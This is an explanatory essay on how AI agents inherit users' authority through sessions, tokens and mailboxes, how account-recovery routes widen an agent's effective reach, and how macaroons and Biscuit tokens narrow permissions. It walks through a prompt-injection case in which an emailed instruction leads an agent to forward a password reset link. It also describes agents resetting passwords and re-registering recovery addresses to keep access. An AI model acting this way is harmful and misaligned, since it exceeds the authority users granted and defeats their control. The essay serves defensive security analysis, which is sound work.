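# What an AI agent may do with borrowed credentials: inherited authority, weak login routes and narrower permissions

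## How an agent comes to act with someone else's authority

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions as well as produce text, such as sending messages, editing files, booking rooms and paying for things. Most of these actions happen on services where people have accounts, and the agent seldom has an account of its own. It uses something its user already has, such as a logged-in browser, a string that a service accepts in place of a login, or a mailbox. What the agent can do therefore depends on login systems that services designed mainly for people.

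### What happens at a login

A user logs in to her webmail by typing a password and touching a security key, a small device that answers a cryptographic challenge. The service checks both and accepts her as the account's owner. This process is called authentication, which the *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as proof that a person possesses and controls one or more authenticators tied to an account. An authenticator is whatever the service accepts as that proof, such as a password, a security key, or a code sent by text or email.

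She then reads a message, deletes another and changes her forwarding address. The service authenticated her only once, in the morning, but it has to decide whether her account is allowed to make each of these requests. This decision to grant access is called authorization.

An agent can act with a user's authority because of the session, the logged-in state that spares the user from typing the password at every click. At login the service issues a secret, which the browser stores, usually in a cookie, and sends back with each later request. Under the *Session Management* chapter of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), a cookie is not an authenticator, and a service may rate a session as weaker than the login that began it but never as stronger. The session ends when it reaches a maximum length or after a set period without activity. Until then, the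 service treats anything that presents the secret as the person who logged in.

### Four ways in

The simplest arrangement puts the agent in the user's browser. It clicks and types on pages where she has already logged in, and the browser sends her login cookie to the service with every request. The agent can therefore do anything she can, unless the service asks for fresh proof of identity before a sensitive step. South (2025) observes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity), that such agents bypass the controls on services' programming interfaces and that their actions are nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's.

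She can withdraw this access by removing the agent from the browser or by logging out, which ends the session for her too. Logging out of one site normally leaves her sessions at the others running. The service can also end the session, but it has no reason to, since everything it receives appears to come from her. NIST wants services to confirm from time to time that the user has not walked away, but an inactivity timer can't confirm this when the agent's clicks reset it.

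Before access tokens, a person who wanted one program to use her account on another service had to give it her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that most of this field builds on, lists the drawbacks. The program had to store the password, and it gained far more access than it needed. She could cut off one program only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any of them exposed everything the password protected.

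In Hardt's example of the remedy, a printing service needs a user's photos from a photo-sharing site. The printing service sends the user to an authorization server that the photo site trusts. She logs in there, not at the printing service, and approves the request. The authorization server then issues the printing service an access token, a string that allows stated kinds of access for a limited time, and the photo site releases the photos when it receives the token. The token's scope specifies the kinds of access allowed, such as reading photos but not deleting them. The printing service often also gets a refresh token, a longer-lived string that it can exchange for new access tokens without asking her again.

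The procedure is the same when an agent takes the printer's place. The authorization server records which program received the token and for what, so the user or the service can cancel that one grant without changing her password. Logging out, however, does not cancel it. NIST warns that access and refresh tokens may stay valid long after the session has ended, and it forbids services to treat a token alone as a sign that the user is present. A separate token also does not guarantee a separate record of what the agent did. South reports that services often log an agent's calls exactly as they log the user's own.

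Some agents have their own accounts. A company may enrol an agent as it would a new employee, with a name, credentials and an entry in the staff directory. The agent then logs in to services under its own name and can reach whatever people have shared with its account, such as a folder or a project. An administrator can close the account, and a colleague who shared a folder can stop sharing it. Closing the account properly may take more than revoking the agent's credentials. South separates that step from removing the agent's identity, because an agent that has lost only its credentials may keep its registration and the trust that other systems place in it. An agent's own account can also have broad permissions, since an administrator in a hurry can give it access to all of the company's systems.

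Access to a mailbox can also give an agent access to the user's other accounts. When someone forgets a password, services usually send a recovery link or code to the email address on file. In the procedure described in *Account recovery and password reset*, a page of documentation from the login software maker Ory, the person who uses the link or code receives a privileged session and must set a new password. An agent that can read the mailbox can read that message, and if it can also open web pages, it can request the reset itself. *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on Martin Fowler's website, raises this worry about people who let agents handle their correspondence. Ory's procedure leaves the account's second authentication factor unchanged, so a new password alone does not open an account that also requires a security key. However, a second factor sent by email does not stop an agent that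 can read the mailbox.

An agent usually gets access to a user's mailbox through a browser session or a token, but that access also lets it reset passwords at other services that never granted it anything. An online shop, for example, treats whoever controls the registered email address as the customer. The shop can't withdraw the agent's permission because it never gave any. The user can prevent further resets by cutting off the agent's access to her mail, but any password it has already changed stays changed until she recovers the account herself.

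### Acting as the user, or for her

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for swapping one token for another, defines two terms that engineers use for these arrangements. Under impersonation, the agent has the user's rights within some context and is indistinguishable from her there. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can see that it is acting on her behalf. Neither term applies to a program that acts only for itself.

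The browser agent impersonates the user, and so does an agent that logs in through a password reset link. Whether an agent with an access token does so depends on what the token contains and how the service uses it. South recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent, so that a log can show who gave the authority and who used it. Without such tokens, a customer who disputes a payment the agent made will find it recorded as her own.

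Delegation and impersonation differ in whether the agent's involvement is visible, not in how much authority the agent receives. Jones and colleagues note that a service can restrict impersonation in scope or time, even to a single use. A delegation token can name the agent and still grant it nearly all of the user's authority.

### What the agent may do and what it can bring about

An agent's granted permissions are the operations its credentials explicitly allow. A token with the scope "read mail", for example, allows only one kind of operation. The agent's effective authority is everything it can bring about with its credentials, including through other accounts they let it get into. In the reset example, the agent's effective authority goes well beyond its granted permissions, because it can get into the shop account even though none of its tokens has a scope that covers the shop.

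The distinction between permission and authority is older than AI agents. Karp (2026), writing on a computer security mailing list, illustrates it with a service that updates a database on request. A caller with permission to invoke the service has the authority to make that update, even without permission to access the database itself. A service that accepts only a new postal address gives its callers much less authority than one that runs any command they send. A list of permissions can therefore be accurate and still misleading. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro (2003) criticized analysts for assuming that only the arrangement of the access graph, the diagram of which parties hold access to which others, controlled access.

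"Authority" sometimes implies entitlement. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhou and Zhang (2026) use it to mean the resources a party may access and the effects it may produce. They point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to anyone. That is right as a rule about what the agent ought to do, but its effective authority depends on which actions succeed when it tries them.

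### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse authority that it holds legitimately. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

The company kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Any customer could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The staff also had the compiler collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to a file in SYSX named STAT, so they gave it a licence to write files in that directory. The billing records were in the same directory, in a file named BILL. A customer who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because the compiler had the licence, and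 the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The customer had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked the compiler's rights. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler cannot refuse every file outside the customer's directory, because customers have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It cannot refuse every file in SYSX, because someone with legitimate access might want to put a file there, and the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing BILL by name would protect only that file. The code was correct when they wrote it and became wrong only when somebody granted the licence.

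Hardy's explanation is that the compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and the licence, but no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two. That would have prevented the accident, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and things other than files also needed protection. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and authorize its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for her own output file, but she could not give it one for BILL because she would not have one.

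A similar problem, cross-site request forgery, later appeared on the web. In NIST's example, a user has her bank open in one window and clicks a malicious link in an email. The click sets off a transfer that the attacker chose, under the authority of her session with the bank.

An agent that reads untrusted text has the same fault in a form that is harder to repair. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that the agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. A stranger who writes to the user has no rights over her mailbox, but if the agent obeys the stranger's message, it acts with her rights, and the request looks valid to the mail service. Hardy's compiler had separate pieces of code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could mark which authority belonged to each. Zhou and Zhang explain that an agent lacks this separation because it works out its next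 step as it runs, from text that mixes the user's instructions with whatever it has found outside. They argue that outside text may properly inform a decision without giving its author any right to direct the agent. That distinction is hard to apply because the language model receives both information and instructions as text.

The harm an injected instruction can do depends on what else the agent has access to. *Agentic Email* borrows the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines untrusted content, sensitive information and a way to communicate with the outside. A mailbox provides all three. The essay describes one person who, as a precaution, gives an agent read-only access to mail and no internet connection, and has it write draft replies to a text file for a human to check. The missing connection matters at least as much as the read-only access, because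 a read-only agent that could still open web pages could find a reset code in the mail and use it.

### How strong is the proof, and how far does the power extend?

How reliably a login proves the user's identity and how much it lets an agent do are separate questions. Suppose a user logs in to her webmail with a security key and lets an agent take over the browser. The login is excellent proof of identity, but the agent can now reach every message she has and perhaps every account that resets through that address. A better security key would not reduce that access. Suppose she also gives a scheduling agent a token that shows only when she is busy, and the agent keeps it in an unprotected file. Anyone who copies the file can use the token, though only to learn when she is busy. The token's narrow scope limits what a thief can learn but does not make the token harder to steal. The two questions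 are connected in account recovery, where control of one account, the mailbox, serves as proof of identity for another.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the use of borrowed credentials, each with different limits. Formal models can prove what follows from a set of access rules, but not that real services follow those rules. Technical standards define what a token can express, which may be more than services implement. Evidence about which recovery routes exist has to come from measurements of live services, which go out of date as the services change. Studies of what people and companies grant their agents show how much authority agents hold, but not how much of it anyone will misuse. Controlled experiments can estimate how often an attack succeeds or a restriction holds, but only for the agents and tasks tested. A case report shows that a failure happened at least once, but not how often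 such failures happen.

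## Formal models of access: an account is as strong as its weakest route

An account that can be opened through a reset link sent to a mailbox may in turn open other accounts, and no single account's settings page shows this. *User account access graphs* (Hammann, Radomirović and colleagues, 2019) proposes a notation that puts a person's accounts, devices, passwords, keys and even paper documents into one diagram. Paper documents are included because a thief with access to someone's letterbox may find credentials that arrived by post. The diagrams describe people's accounts, but an agent that borrows a person's credentials can be added to the same diagram, and its position there shows what it can get into.

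### Nodes, arrows and routes

Each account, device or credential is a node in a graph. An arrow from a password to a mailbox means that the password helps to open the mailbox. Arrows have colours, and each colour of arrow into an account marks one route into it. To use a route, a person needs everything its arrows come from, but any one route is enough. Formally, the graph consists of nodes *V*, colours *C* and a set of coloured arrows *E* ⊆ *V* × *V* × *C*. The colours have meaning only at the node where the arrows end, as Cooper (2024) explains in *PyTac*, a student project at Edinburgh, so red arrows into a phone have nothing to do with red arrows into a mailbox.

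*I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a phone and a mailbox. Unlocking the phone takes the phone itself and either a fingerprint or a PIN, so there are two routes, each with two parts. The mailbox opens with a password, which its owner can recover by text message. Her phone displays incoming texts on the lock screen, so one arrow runs from the locked phone to the texts and another from the texts to the mailbox. A thief who cannot unlock the phone can therefore still take over the mailbox. The unlocked phone leads to a mail session that the owner has left open, which has its own node because an open session may not allow critical changes such as setting a new password.

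Cooper considers what happens when the owner of a similar phone adds a third way to unlock it that requires the phone, a password and a fingerprint together. The phone becomes hardly any safer, since both two-part routes still work. Adding a route can make an account easier to enter but never harder, and giving an agent access adds a route.

### Backdoors and transitive trust

Hammann and colleagues say an account has a backdoor when recovering it is easier than logging in normally. More precisely, it has a backdoor for an attacker who can get in by using at least one recovery method, either the account's own or that of a connected account, but not through normal logins alone. One attacker they consider intercepts text messages, for example by persuading the phone company to issue a new SIM card for the victim's number. Other attackers know the victim's passwords, know weak secrets such as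 the answers to security questions, or have stolen a device without knowing any secrets. The mailbox in their example has a backdoor for the attacker who intercepts texts and, because of the lock screen, for the phone thief. It has none for someone who knows the password, since that person can log in normally.

A backdoor into one account also opens the accounts connected to it. If a weak recovery method opens someone's Google account, it also opens every site where she signs in with Google. *SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021), a study of login codes sent by text message, gives the example of an Expedia account that anyone logged in to the linked Gmail account can open without further authentication. The study also describes connections that users never set up. One account may display a real name, an identity number or a bank card number that an intruder can use to authenticate to another service.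 A mailbox can supply many such details, because old messages contain invoices, addresses and scanned documents. A graph drawn only from recovery settings omits these connections.

The transitive trust problem is that an account's security can depend on systems its provider doesn't control. For example, a shop that sends password reset links by email relies on the mail provider's login. If the mail provider accepts codes sent by text, the shop also relies on the phone company's procedure for replacing SIM cards.

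### Grading the routes

*Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (Büttner and Gruschka, 2024) rates authenticators as low, medium or high, based on the assurance levels in American and European identity standards. Things a person knows, such as a password or PIN, are low, codes from a text message or an authenticator app are medium, and security keys and smart cards are high.

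Two rules extend these grades to accounts. Where a route has several parts, it takes the maximum of their grades, because an intruder has to obtain all of them, including the hardest. Where an account has several routes, it takes the minimum, because an intruder can choose the easiest. For an account *v*, the grade *s* is

*s*(*v*) = min over routes *R* into *v* of [ max over parts *u* of *R* of *s*(*u*) ].

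*When the Password Doesn't Work*, a paper on how websites let people back in without a password, argues informally that if a site's fallback check is weaker against impostors than its password check, the fallback limits the security of the account.

A programmer logs in to her account at a code-hosting site with a password and a security key. If she can't log in, the site emails her a link that is enough on its own to let her back in. She logs in to her email with a password and a code sent by text message.

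- Mailbox: max(low, medium) = medium.
- Normal login to the code-hosting account: max(low, high) = high.
- Recovery by emailed link: medium, the grade of the mailbox.
- Code-hosting account: min(high, medium) = medium.

Someone who knows her mailbox password and can intercept her texts can get into the code-hosting account without the security key. For that attacker, the code-hosting account has a backdoor but the mailbox does not, because he enters the mailbox through its normal login. Replacing the mailbox's text code with a security key would raise both accounts' grades to high. A better key for the code-hosting account would not raise its grade.

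### Adding an agent that outsiders can steer

Suppose the programmer now lets an agent read her mail and send messages, and an outsider can steer the agent by writing to her. He goes to the code-hosting site, enters her email address and claims to have forgotten the password. The site emails her a reset link. He also emails her an instruction to forward the link to him, and the agent obeys, which gets him into the account without her password, a code or her phone.

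Büttner and Gruschka's scale has no grade for this route, so it needs an extra grade, "none", below low, for routes that require no authenticator. Someone can now read the mailbox either by logging in (medium) or by steering the agent (none), so the mailbox's grade is none. The recovery route through the emailed link also falls to none, and the code-hosting account becomes min(high, none) = none. The security key still protects the normal login, but the outsider can get in through the recovery link instead.

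If the site then requires the security key as well as the link for recovery, the recovery route's strength becomes max(none, high) = high, and the account's strength becomes min(high, high) = high.

| Arrangement | Reading the mailbox | Normal login | Recovery | Code-hosting account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | medium | high | medium | medium |
| Agent that an outsider can steer | none | high | none | none |
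| Same agent, key required for recovery | none | high | high | high |

A part graded none adds nothing to a joint requirement, so the key provides all the protection in the last row. The repair covers only this account. The outsider can still have her messages forwarded to him, and every other account that opens with just an emailed link is still graded none.

The repair also makes it easier for the programmer to lock herself out. Büttner and Gruschka measure this risk with a separate accessibility score. They list the smallest combinations of things that let a user in, such as a phone, a key or something she remembers. Each thing gets a value of 1 divided by the number of combinations that contain it. Each combination takes the lowest value among its members, and the score is the sum of these values over all combinations. The score is a lower bound on how many things she has to lose before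 she is locked out.

Suppose the programmer keeps her code-hosting password on paper, remembers her mailbox password and has no mail session open anywhere. Before the repair, she can get in with either the paper and key or her memory and phone. These combinations share no items, so the score is 1 + 1 = 2. After the repair, she needs either the paper and key or her memory, phone and key. The key now appears in both combinations and is worth ½, so the score falls to ½ + ½ = 1. Losing the key alone would lock her out. If she registers a spare key, there are four combinations and each item appears in two of them, so the score returns to 4 × ½ = 2.

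### What a grade leaves out

The grades are coarse. A text code alone is graded medium, and so is a text code with a password, although getting both is harder. Text codes and authenticator apps also share a grade, although a fraudulent SIM card gives an attacker the text codes but not the app's codes.

The maximum rule also assumes that the parts of a route are separate. Büttner and Gruschka point out that one phone may both hold the password and receive the code, so the phone alone is enough to enter an account with two-factor login. An access graph can represent this with arrows from the phone to both authenticators, but a calculation that starts from the authenticators' grades does not account for it.

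An account's grade can be wrong because of an assumption the analyst had to make. Büttner and Gruschka could not examine the recovery mailboxes of the people they surveyed, so they assumed the worst case and graded every mailbox low. None of the 94 Google accounts in their sample was graded high, but for accounts with a recovery address that result depends partly on this assumption, which makes the grade too low for a user whose recovery mailbox requires a security key.

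A grade helps identify the missing safeguard, but it does not measure how likely the programmer is to lose her account this month. A grade of "none" means that an attacker does not have to get past any authenticator. It would be the same for an agent that obeys half of all injected instructions and one that obeys one in ten thousand.

Some services ask for more proof when a login looks unusual, for example because it comes from an unfamiliar device. Büttner and Gruschka left these checks out because their graphs have fixed requirements, though they say that Google uses such checks. An outsider who requests a reset from his own computer may therefore face a check that the graph does not contain, while an agent working in the user's own browser may never face it, because the service already recognizes the device. Büttner and Gruschka also left out recovery through Apple's customer service,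 which is hard to reduce to a list of authenticators.

### How far the agent can get

The grades measure how hard it is to get in. A different calculation on the same graph gives the agent's effective authority. Walker (2023), in *Graph-Driven Security*, a master's thesis, sets out the step it needs. A participant *has access* to certain nodes and *could access* another node if it has every part of at least one route into it. It may then gain that node. To find the agent's effective authority, one starts with what the agent holds, adds every account for which one route is complete, and repeats this with the longer list until a pass adds nothing. If *H* is what the agent holds at the start, then

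*A*₀ = *H*, and *A*ₖ₊₁ = *A*ₖ together with every node that has a route lying wholly inside *A*ₖ.

The graph has a finite number of nodes and every pass but the last adds at least one, so the procedure always ends.

Suppose an agent holds an open mail session and can use the web. The code-hosting site accepts an emailed link, as it did before the repair, and an old second mailbox has the main one as its recovery address. The first pass adds both accounts. The second pass adds a deployment service, which puts the programmer's software online and lets her sign in with her code-hosting account, and a photo archive that sends reset links to the old mailbox. Her bank requires her phone and a PIN that she has never written down, so the third pass adds nothing and the procedure stops, leaving the agent with four accounts in addition to the original mail session.

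Starting from a given account, Hammann and colleagues identify its access sets, the minimal sets of nodes from which someone can reach it, directly or through other accounts. An agent can reach the account exactly when it holds everything in at least one of these sets. To keep the agent out, the user therefore has to make sure it lacks something from every set. In one study participant's graph, every access set for the bank account contained its PIN, and no other node led to that PIN.

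#### Why holding less never yields more

When two agents are on the same graph and the larger holds everything the smaller holds, any route that is complete for the smaller agent is also complete for the larger. After every pass, including the last, the larger agent's list therefore contains everything on the smaller agent's list. This means that taking a credential away from an agent can never extend its reach. Attenuation, which means passing on a credential that allows less than the original, depends on this property.

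Removing some of the agent's access may not reduce its reach by much, however. Suppose the programmer replaces her agent's full control of the mailbox with permission only to read mail. With web access, the agent can still reach all four of the other accounts, because it can read the reset links. One participant in Hammann and colleagues' study named seven accounts that had a password and could be recovered by email. An agent with web access and permission only to read the recovery mailbox could get into each of those seven, unless the service asked for something more. Limiting the agent to a folder that receives no reset messages would close these routes, even if the agent could delete everything in that folder.

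#### The user's own reach as a ceiling

The comparison also applies to the agent and its user. An agent that holds only its user's credentials cannot enter any account that she could not enter herself, but those credentials may open much more than she thinks. Hammann and colleagues drew access graphs with 20 people, and after seeing the results one participant remarked that "everything is almost accessible if they have your phone". In 14 of the 20 graphs, the most central node, the one that contributed most to the ways into other nodes, was a phone, tablet or computer. An agent that controls a user's computer may therefore, from the start, be able to reach nearly everything she can.

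The ceiling no longer applies when the agent has credentials that the user lacks, as Hardy's compiler did with its licence to write in the system directory. Suppose logging in to a company's server requires both a deployment key and a code emailed to an employee. The employee has only the mailbox and the company's agent has only the key, so neither can log in. If the employee connects her mailbox to the agent, the agent can log in by itself, and it can now access more than the combined total of what the two could access separately.

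An outsider who steers an agent combines credentials in the same way. He may have bought a leaked password for a site that also sends a second code by email. He can't read the email and the agent doesn't have the password, but his password and the agent's access to the email are together enough to log in.

### Inherited sessions

An agent in the user's browser starts at the node for the open session. In Hammann and colleagues' example, arrows reach that node from the full mailbox account and from the unlocked phone. Anyone who can log in to the mailbox can open a session, and the phone already has one open. Under the minimum rule, the session's grade can be lower than the mailbox's but not higher. This agrees with NIST's rule for rating sessions.

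In that example, no arrow leads from the open session back to the full mailbox account. If the mail provider asks for the password again before changing security settings, an agent that holds only the session cannot change them. This protects that mailbox, but not the other accounts whose reset links arrive in it. For one participant, an open session in one mailbox was enough to recover full access to a second. An agent given only that session would have had limited access to the first mailbox but could have taken complete control of the second, which the user had not given it.

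The second mailbox in turn led back to a session in the first. Seven of the 20 participants had at least one such cycle in their graphs, and three of the cycles consisted of two mailboxes that recovered each other. Both mailboxes in such a pair get the grade of the weaker one. If mailbox A has a login with grade high, mailbox B has one with grade low, and either recovers the other, then A = min(high, B) and B = min(low, A), so both are low. (Setting both to none would also satisfy the equations, but no route from outside the pair has that grade, so the highest solution is the right one.)

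A user who opens a separate mailbox for her agent should therefore check whether either mailbox can be used to recover the other. Using her main mailbox to recover the agent's gives the agent no extra access, but if the agent's mailbox is registered as a recovery address for her main one, the agent can use it to get into her main mailbox.

### Is an agent bounded by the weakest authenticator upstream?

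In terms of strength, an agent's access is roughly limited by the weakest authenticator upstream of it, meaning the weakest proof of identity on the way to the agent's credentials. Suppose the programmer protects her mailbox with a security key but logs in to the agent provider's website with only a password. Anyone who learns that password can tell the agent to read her mail. The grade for reading the mailbox falls to min(high, low) = low, and so does the grade for the code-hosting account if an emailed link opens it. Her login at the agent provider limits the grade of every account the agent can reach.

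Even here, the weakest *route* sets the limit, not the weakest authenticator, and a route is as strong as its strongest part. A login that requires both a password and a security key is still highly secure, although the password is the weaker of the two, because an intruder also needs the key.

The claim is misleading as a statement about reach. The procedure for effective authority starts from what the agent holds, so a security key on the programmer's login at the agent provider would raise that login's grade without changing the agent's reach. A weak authenticator lets more people use the agent's power but doesn't reduce it, so the word "bounded" is also misleading because it suggests that a weak authenticator limits that power.

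An agent's reach does depend on the authenticators protecting the accounts it might enter next. When the code-hosting site required a security key for recovery, the account's grade rose, and an agent without the key could no longer reach the account. Nor could that agent reach the deployment service, if its only route there was to sign in with the code-hosting account.

An account is graded medium when the procedure can reach it starting from all the authenticators graded medium or below, but not from only those graded low or below. The grade therefore describes what an outsider must obtain to reach the account, some of which an agent may already hold.

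### When the agent can change the graph

*Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a 2023 conference, extends the fixed graph described so far to one that changes over time. The extended graph records who currently has access to each node. Participants can gain or lose access, create and delete accounts, and add or remove access methods. The paper also introduces tactics, short programs that combine such operations to describe an attack or a defence.

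Arnaboldi and colleagues applied this to phone attacks that became public in 2023. According to Walker, a thief with an iPhone and its PIN could take over everything connected to the owner's Apple account. Cooper reports that the tactic for this attack includes a step that tries to remove every access method from the account, and that the analysis showed the attack would not work on an Android phone. A fixed graph can show that the thief gets in, but not that the owner is locked out.

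Changes of this kind also let an agent's reach extend beyond its user's. Suppose an agent has got into the programmer's code-hosting account through an emailed link, and the site lets anyone who is logged in change the recovery address. The agent creates a new mailbox, registers it as the recovery address and removes hers. At the start it could reach only what the programmer could, but it now controls a mailbox that she can't open and that gives access to her account. If she then revokes the agent's access to her mail, it can still get into the code-hosting account through the new mailbox. The site could prevent this by asking for the security key before it changes a recovery address.

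Graphs also change without any attack. Radomirović (2025), in *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs*, observes that each user's collection of accounts is unique and constantly changing, partly because companies introduce and withdraw login and recovery methods. A calculation of an agent's effective authority is therefore only as current as the graph it uses, and that graph is seldom complete. Hammann and colleagues interviewed each participant for 60 to 90 minutes and recorded between 30 and 59 nodes, but did not try to list every account. Omitting an existing route can only make the agent's calculated reach too small, while omitting a requirement that the service enforces, such as a risk check, can only make it too large.

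## Formal models of narrowing: how a credential can be made to allow less

An agent can be limited to less than its user may do only if it has a different credential from the user's, or if the service checks more than whether the credential is valid. Formal models show that both are possible, so in theory an agent can have far less authority than its user. The models also show which conditions the limits depend on.

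### Speaking for the user and acting for her

*A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, by Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, set out a logic in the early 1990s for deciding whether to grant a request. In this logic, a "principal" is anyone or anything whose requests a service can recognize, such as a user, computer, group or cryptographic key. For each operation, the service keeps an access control list of the principals whose requests it grants.

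If A *speaks for* B, written A ⇒ B, the service treats every request from A as if B had made it. A can then do everything B can, even if no access list names A. The relation is also transitive. A session cookie speaks for the user who logged in, an agent that can send the cookie speaks for the session, and a sub-agent whose requests the agent passes on unchecked speaks for the agent, so all of them speak for the user. If the agent follows any instructions a stranger emails to it, the stranger in effect speaks for the user too. *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, a companion paper by Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, treats authentication as one application of the same relation, since a login establishes which person a channel speaks for.

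The "speaks for" relation passes on all of a principal's authority, so it describes impersonation. For delegation, Abadi and colleagues define a compound principal, "B for A", meaning B acting on A's behalf. Suppose an agent requests a document from a file server in the user's name and presents a certificate in which she delegates to it. The server then checks the document's access list for "the agent for the user", which may be missing even if the user is listed. Without a certificate, the server has only the agent's claim to act for her, which the logic treats as a weaker principal. A sub-agent appears as "C for (B for A)", so a server can trust a long chain less than a short one.

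A compound principal can have fewer rights than the user or more, and Abadi and colleagues give an example of each. A file server may refuse to send a user's files to a workstation known to be malicious, even if she has logged in there. It may also let a machine read a program that she may only run, if the machine is trusted to run it without showing it to her. The logic allows a service to give an agent fewer rights than its user, but someone has to write the access control lists that way.

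A principal can also reduce its own powers by adopting a role, as when an administrator works as a normal user to avoid serious mistakes. Someone who holds only the restricted identity cannot get the full one back. But Abadi and colleagues note that a process working for the user may keep the credentials for the user's original identity. An agent running in a restricted role on a user's laptop is therefore restricted only if it cannot reach the unrestricted session in another browser window.

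### Three limits and what they have in common

A simple rule guarantees that the agent's list is no longer than the user's. The agent may perform an operation only if the user may perform it, the agent's own ceiling allows it, and the grant for the current task covers it. If *U*, *C* and *G* are the sets of permissions under each limit, the agent's permissions are their intersection:

*P* = *U* ∩ *C* ∩ *G*.

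Suppose a user can read, write, delete and share the files in each of ten folders. If we count each operation on each folder separately, she has 4 × 10 = 40 permissions. Her company never lets agents delete or share files, and her agent's task today involves only the invoices folder. The agent gives part of the work to a sub-agent that only needs to read files.

| Who holds the permissions | Operations | Folders | Permissions |
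|---|---|---|---|
| User | read, write, delete, share | 10 | 40 |
| Agent under the company's ceiling | read, write | 10 | 20 |
| Agent with the task grant | read, write | 1 | 2 |
| Sub-agent | read | 1 | 1 |

Even if the task grant named all four operations on the invoices, the agent would have only two, because a grant cannot restore what the ceiling removes. The limits give the same result in any order, and adding another can never add a permission. If the user loses her right to write to the invoices folder, the agent loses it too, provided the service looks up her rights at each request. But a token that lists "read and write invoices" may keep working until it expires.

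Tymshare's compiler in effect had the union of the customer's rights and its own. Limiting it to the intersection would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording statistics, because customers had no right to write in the statistics directory either. To avoid both problems, the compiler would have to write the statistics as itself and the debugging output as "the compiler for the customer". Similarly, a company's agent that keeps its own records needs its own rights to write them, but it must not use those rights when it carries out a request from someone else.

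### Macaroons: restrictions that a holder cannot remove

A service can look up these limits, or the credential can carry them. In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) proposed a credential that carries its own limits. They started from the web cookie, which is simple and familiar but, they note, easy to steal and broad in what it allows. A macaroon is a similar token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats.

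The construction uses HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short signature. Anyone with the key can recompute the signature, but nobody can feasibly work back from the signature to the key. With the invoices example, it works like this:

1. The file service chooses an identifier for the token and signs it with a secret key *K*, giving *S*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier). It sends the identifier and *S*₀ to the user.
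2. The user adds the caveat "read or write only" and signs it with the previous signature as the key, so *S*₁ = HMAC(*S*₀, "read or write only").
3. She adds "invoices folder only" in the same way, so *S*₂ = HMAC(*S*₁, "invoices folder only"). She gives the agent the identifier, both caveats and *S*₂, but neither of the earlier signatures.
4. The agent adds "read only" for its sub-agent, computes *S*₃ = HMAC(*S*₂, "read only"), and passes on the identifier, the three caveats and *S*₃.
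5. The sub-agent sends all of this to the service with its request. The service starts from *K*, recomputes the chain and compares the result with *S*₃. If they match, it checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

The sub-agent can't delete "read only" because the shorter chain is valid only with *S*₂, and it has only *S*₃. If it changes the wording of a caveat, the recomputed signature no longer matches. Adding a caveat that reads "all operations allowed" has no effect, because the request still has to satisfy the others. Expiry times work the same way. The effective expiry is the earliest of the original time and any that later holders added (Madden, 2024).

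A user or agent can narrow a macaroon, a type of token, without contacting the service, which makes macaroons convenient for an agent that starts many short-lived helpers. Birgisson and colleagues claim that macaroons are as efficient and as easy to deploy as cookies.

The protection applies only to someone who never held the broader version. The agent still has *S*₂ after it narrows the token, and a sub-agent that can read the agent's memory or files can copy *S*₂. An agent also doesn't restrict itself by adding a caveat to its own token if it keeps the original.

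*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) describes macaroons as bearer credentials, which means that anyone who holds one can use it. A caveat can limit when, where, by whom and for what purpose a macaroon is used, but if a macaroon has only the caveats above, a thief can use it just as the sub-agent can.

Accepting the same token at several services creates a further problem. Each service needs the key *K* to recompute the chain, and any service that has *K* can create a new token with no caveats. This matters little if the file service both issues and checks its own tokens, but it matters a great deal if ten companies share the key. Birgisson and colleagues also outlined a version based on certificates, which López-Alt studies alongside the shared-secret version. Madden gives a more practical reason for hesitation, which is that macaroons have no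 standard and few people like the library that serves as one.

### Biscuit and the Agent Identity Protocol

Biscuit, a newer token format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a Biscuit token as a chain of signed blocks, where a holder can add blocks but not remove them. A service checks the chain with a public key, which can't be used to forge tokens. The blocks state restrictions, such as "the tool is search or browse" or "the budget is at most 50", in Datalog, a small language of logical facts and rules.

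A macaroon caveat can contain any condition that the verifying service can interpret. The OAuth caveats in Madden's talk include expiry times, for example, so Prakash's argument that macaroon caveats are too simple for time limits and budgets seems overstated. Datalog's advantage is that it gives services using Biscuit a shared language for such conditions, whereas services using macaroons have to agree on one.

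Biscuit does not specify how a service finds out which agent signed a block, or how the token travels with a request. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) adds both, with rules for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, and for a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to each other. In his example, a user asks an agent to research climate policy. Her system signs a first block that allows searching and email, a budget of 500 cents, at most three delegations and 30 minutes. The agent then delegates to a specialist agent by adding a block that allows only searching and 100 cents, and that must state the reason for the delegation. The specialist sends the whole chain to a search server, which checks the signatures and confirms that every block allows the request. Afterwards the specialist can add a signed record of the result and its cost, which proves who reported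 the cost but not that the report is true.

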